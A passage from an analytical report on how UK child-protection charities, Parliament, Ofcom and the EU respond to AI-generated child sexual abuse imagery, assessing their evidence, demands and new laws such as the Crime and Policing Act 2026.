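Images of children who do not exist are a harder case, but the charities argue that these do harm too. Frost says that AI images create demand for abuse imagery, make sexual violence towards children seem normal and make it harder for the authorities to identify real children who need help. Deborah Denis, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's chief executive, adds that sexual fantasy about children reinforces the attraction. Supporters of the substitution argument expect the opposite, that the images will satisfy that interest. Denis draws on the charity's relevant experience from three decades of work with offenders,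 but she cites no study that compares people who use synthetic images with people who do not. Frost's point about identification is stronger because it does not depend on how the images affect viewers.

Frost uses the 91% to argue that people do not view AI images "in isolation". The figure counts against the simplest form of the substitution argument, in which AI images attract people who never look at anything else, because very few of these callers fitted that description.

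But the callers reported what they had ever viewed, so the figure does not show the order. The 91% would include a man who looked at photographs for ten years and then switched entirely to AI images, as the substitution argument predicts. It would also include a man who began with AI images and moved on to photographs, as the charity fears, and a man who views both every week. Any mixture of the three could produce the same percentage.

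The callers also chose to call, or felt they had to after an arrest. People who view only AI images may not call because they believe the images are legal or hurt nobody. They may also be less likely to be arrested, because a newly generated image matches no hash. Both would leave them underrepresented on the helpline and push the 91% up. Reasons it might be too low are less obvious, though people who view only AI images might be at an earlier stage and readier to ask for help.

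British law bans realistic synthetic images whatever the answer. Settling the question would require evidence of how much photographic material the same people viewed before and after they started using AI images, and it would have to include people who never called a helpline.

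## What the charities ask of AI developers and governments

On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Home Office and the IWF held an event in London about AI-generated imagery. Suella Braverman, then home secretary, used it to promote a joint statement on the problem. The IWF's *AI must be a force for good and not a threat* (2023) counted 27 signatories that day, and the version of the UK government's *Joint Statement* (2023) from a week later lists 33. The 33 include all three charities, Stability AI, TikTok, Snapchat, the US Department of Justice and the Australian and German governments. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles huge lists of image links for training AI models, also signed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are not on the list.

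The signatories resolved to work together and sustain "technical innovation" against child sexual abuse, and agreed to act on the risks from AI "as appropriate". The statement gives companies at the frontier of AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce misuse. It does not mention training data and contains no tests, deadlines or penalties, so a company could honour all of it without changing a product.

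Weeks later, in December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's best-known training dataset, which predated the statement, contained links to more than 3,000 suspected abuse images. Image generators trained on it may have learned partly from photographs of real abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without the links that the IWF and other organisations had helped it identify.

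Stability AI joined the IWF in July 2024 and gained access to its Hash List (IWF, 2024). The company cannot use the list to tell whether its own models will generate new abuse images, and the announcement did not include a promise to test for that. The joint statement may have encouraged steps like joining the IWF, but its effect is hard to judge because it included no request for progress reports.

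### Three different requests

In the Internet Watch Foundation's July 2025 release on AI videos, all three charities said they wanted technology companies to consider children's safety when designing their products, but they differed on how to bring that about.

In the July release, the IWF called on the government to honour its manifesto commitment to binding regulation of AI models. In March 2026 it set out what an AI Bill should contain. Developers would have to test a system before release to ensure that nobody could adapt it to generate CSAM. They would also have to build in protections from the start, moderate content, and use resources such as the IWF's Hash List and URL List to keep known abuse images out of training data.

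The IWF stands to benefit from some of these requests, because its paying members get the Hash List and it hopes to be one of the bodies that test models. But few organisations are legally allowed to hold the material needed to compile such a list, so developers would have little choice but to rely on the IWF or a similar body.

The NSPCC asked for developers of generative AI to have a statutory duty of care to children. A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm for as long as it offers a product, so it would reach further than a test before release and could cover harms other than abuse imagery. The request is also vaguer, since Rani Govender, the NSPCC's policy manager for child safety online, did not say in the press release what a developer would have to do or who would check. In a statement published by the Internet Watch Foundation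 in January 2026, the NSPCC's chief executive, Chris Sherwood, urged the communications regulator, Ofcom, to use every tool it has under the Online Safety Act. That suggests the NSPCC sees Ofcom as the natural enforcer.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation asked for less. Frost said that companies have a "critical responsibility" to design platforms that protect children, and that the charity was working with them to show deterrence messages to people looking for CSAM, including AI-generated imagery. She did not ask for a new law. This work can start without one, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

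The charities' requests are compatible. The IWF wants image generators to be unable to produce illegal pictures. If someone asks for one, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation wants the service to tell them that the request is illegal and where to get help. If the model produced the picture anyway, the NSPCC's proposed duty of care could make the developer accountable.

The politicians quoted in the July release disagreed about what the law should target. Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, pointed to new offences for people who own the tools or manuals. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, argued for a regulatory framework that would make safety by design a basic principle.

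### The Savanta poll

The IWF published a poll by Savanta alongside its March 2026 demands. Savanta surveyed 2,204 UK adults online and weighted the results by age, gender, region and social grade. According to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), 82% said the government should introduce regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design and "futureproofed from causing harm". In answer to another question, 78% supported making companies test for AI-related harms before releasing a product.

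Those are the IWF's paraphrases, since its release does not quote the questions. In the release's opening line, the IWF describes the 82% as wanting "uncensored" AI systems made safe, but its fuller paraphrase further down omits the word "uncensored".

The sample is a reasonable size, but the question's wording makes the 82% weak evidence of support for a particular bill. The question, as paraphrased, is about safety and leaves out drawbacks such as slower releases or limits on lawful uses, so few people would say no. It also does not mention child abuse imagery. The 78% is closer to what the IWF wants, though "AI-related harms" is very broad. This campaign polling shows broad goodwill towards regulating AI.

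### What Parliament has passed

Parliament has acted against the tools offenders use before regulating the developers whose models offenders adapt. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating abuse images, including programs and online services. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers tools for both realistic and prohibited non-photographic images in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but only tools for realistic images in Scotland.

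The offence fills a gap in the law, because the images were already illegal but the models that offenders had adapted to produce them were not. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new measures, cites an anonymous webpage found by the IWF with links to models adapted to show 128 named victims of abuse. Removing individual pictures achieves little, because anyone with such a model can keep generating new images of the same child.

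However, the government says in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It is aimed at people who adapt models specifically to make them better at producing CSAM, and does not cover a company that releases an ordinary model which somebody else later adapts. Websites that store models for their users are also protected if they did not know what a file was and remove it promptly once they find out. The IWF could use that condition, because a website that ignored a notice about a particular model might lose its protection.

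The Act also extends the law on "paedophile manuals". The 2015 offence excluded pseudo-photographs, so it did not necessarily cover guides to making realistic AI images. The IWF had been finding such guides since 2023. Section 75 makes the offence cover them in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

None of these offences took effect when the Act passed. Section 255 leaves the start date to the home secretary or, for some provisions, to the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June. In late August the official text still marked the offences covering AI tools and manuals as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Ministers can start them by regulation at any time, so they may have come into force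 by December. Until they are in force, possessing an adapted model is not an offence under the new sections, although using it to make an abuse image is already a crime.

By contrast, border officers' power to scan phones and laptops for CSAM took effect immediately. Like hash matching, the scan detects only known images.

### Permission to test

The IWF called for compulsory testing of AI models, but someone who tests whether a model will produce a realistic abuse image may end up making one, which is a crime. The IWF (2025) explained that this made it difficult to check AI products properly, even for people trying to make them safer.

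On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for approved testers. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson set out the amendments, which also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, led with a doubling of the IWF's AI reports in the first ten months of 2025. According to its notes, the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period.

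The Act now includes the defence as a power for the home secretary to permit relevant organisations to possess image-generators for purposes such as testing. A tester needs that permission before relying on the defence. The government had said that AI developers could qualify, as well as bodies like the IWF.

The IWF welcomed the change but pointed out that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". Developers can now hope to test lawfully, but a careless one can still choose not to test. However, Parliament had to permit testing first, because it could hardly require companies to run tests that might make their staff criminals.

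Other parts of the Act come closer to regulating companies. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that AI chatbots must protect users from illegal content, including CSAM, and that the Act bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The IWF had campaigned for that ban. The chatbot measure resembles part of the NSPCC's duty of care, but it concerns illegal content, while the NSPCC wants developers to consider children's wellbeing more generally.

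### Ofcom's new rules

Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (16 November 2026) announced stricter rules for websites and apps under the Online Safety Act. The rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF says its evidence helped shape the rules.

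Large platforms will have to look for abuse images that nobody has seen or hashed before, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). This part of the package matters more for AI-generated imagery because it could catch newly generated images, which hash matching misses. It covers only content that users share publicly. All platforms that host users' content will also have to permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM, with some exceptions, including for victims.

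The government's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026) calls the rules "new laws", but they will not take effect until February 2027, and only if Parliament approves them. They cover what people share on platforms, so they will not stop someone from generating and keeping images on their own computer.

### The appeal to Europe

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also lobbies the EU, because nearly all the material it finds is on foreign servers, where British law has little force. In July 2025 it objected to a proposed directive on child sexual abuse. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had taken a position that would allow people to possess AI-generated CSAM for "personal use", which British law does not allow.

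The IWF called the exception a loophole. If the exception became law, police who found such images on someone's computer might have to prove that the person intended to distribute them. Proving intent would be difficult if the person had made the images and never posted any.

In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was still urging EU lawmakers to introduce a "zero-tolerance ban" on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery and the tools used to create it. The IWF appealed for EU action again on 5 October, when it released its figures for the first half of the year. Pandey reported that girls appeared in 98% of the AI images for which analysts had recorded age and gender. Once the EU adopts a directive, each member state must write it into national law, so it would take time before courts could apply a ban.

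The IWF has also campaigned for the EU to restore a lapsed exemption from its privacy rules. The exemption had let messaging services scan voluntarily for abuse images.

### Old models and private messages

Rules on new models, however strict, would not affect the models people already have. Offenders adapt ordinary models such as Stability AI's, which the company said had been downloaded 178 million times from one popular website by July 2024. Many of those will be repeat downloads, and most users have no criminal purpose, but nobody can recall the copies or add safeguards to them.

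The IWF partly concedes the point. It says today's imagery comes from a period when developers did not consistently build in safeguards, and it wants them to do so in the next models. Its data support the idea that new models matter, since the surge in AI videos in 2025 followed the spread of better video tools. Rules on those tools might have slowed the surge, even though it was already too late to control older image generators.

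The IWF's proposed standard, that tests "ensure" nobody can adapt a model to generate CSAM, is harder to defend. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and correct faults as they appear. Testers can show that a downloadable model resists the methods they tried, but they cannot rule out every method that somebody might try later. Read strictly, the standard could keep almost all downloadable image generators off the market, even for lawful uses. A looser version would be workable but would allow some models that can be adapted to generate CSAM. The IWF does not specify in its recommendations which version it intends, and either would be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer who publishes a model for free.

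Detection raises privacy concerns. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* reports that experts fear extending checks to file-sharing and other services would set a bad precedent. Campaigners for wider scanning reply that abusers use encrypted services to escape detection. Some want phones to check images before encryption, but Ofcom says it has no power to regulate devices. For encrypted group chats, its guidance instead lets platforms judge a group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. Martin reports that Ofcom accepts that even this "may interfere significantly with users’ privacy".

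The privacy objection is stronger for new AI images than for known photographs. Finding new images requires a classifier, which will sometimes flag an innocent family photograph. On a private service, someone might then have to look at that photograph. Testing a model before release avoids this problem because it does not require searching anyone's messages.
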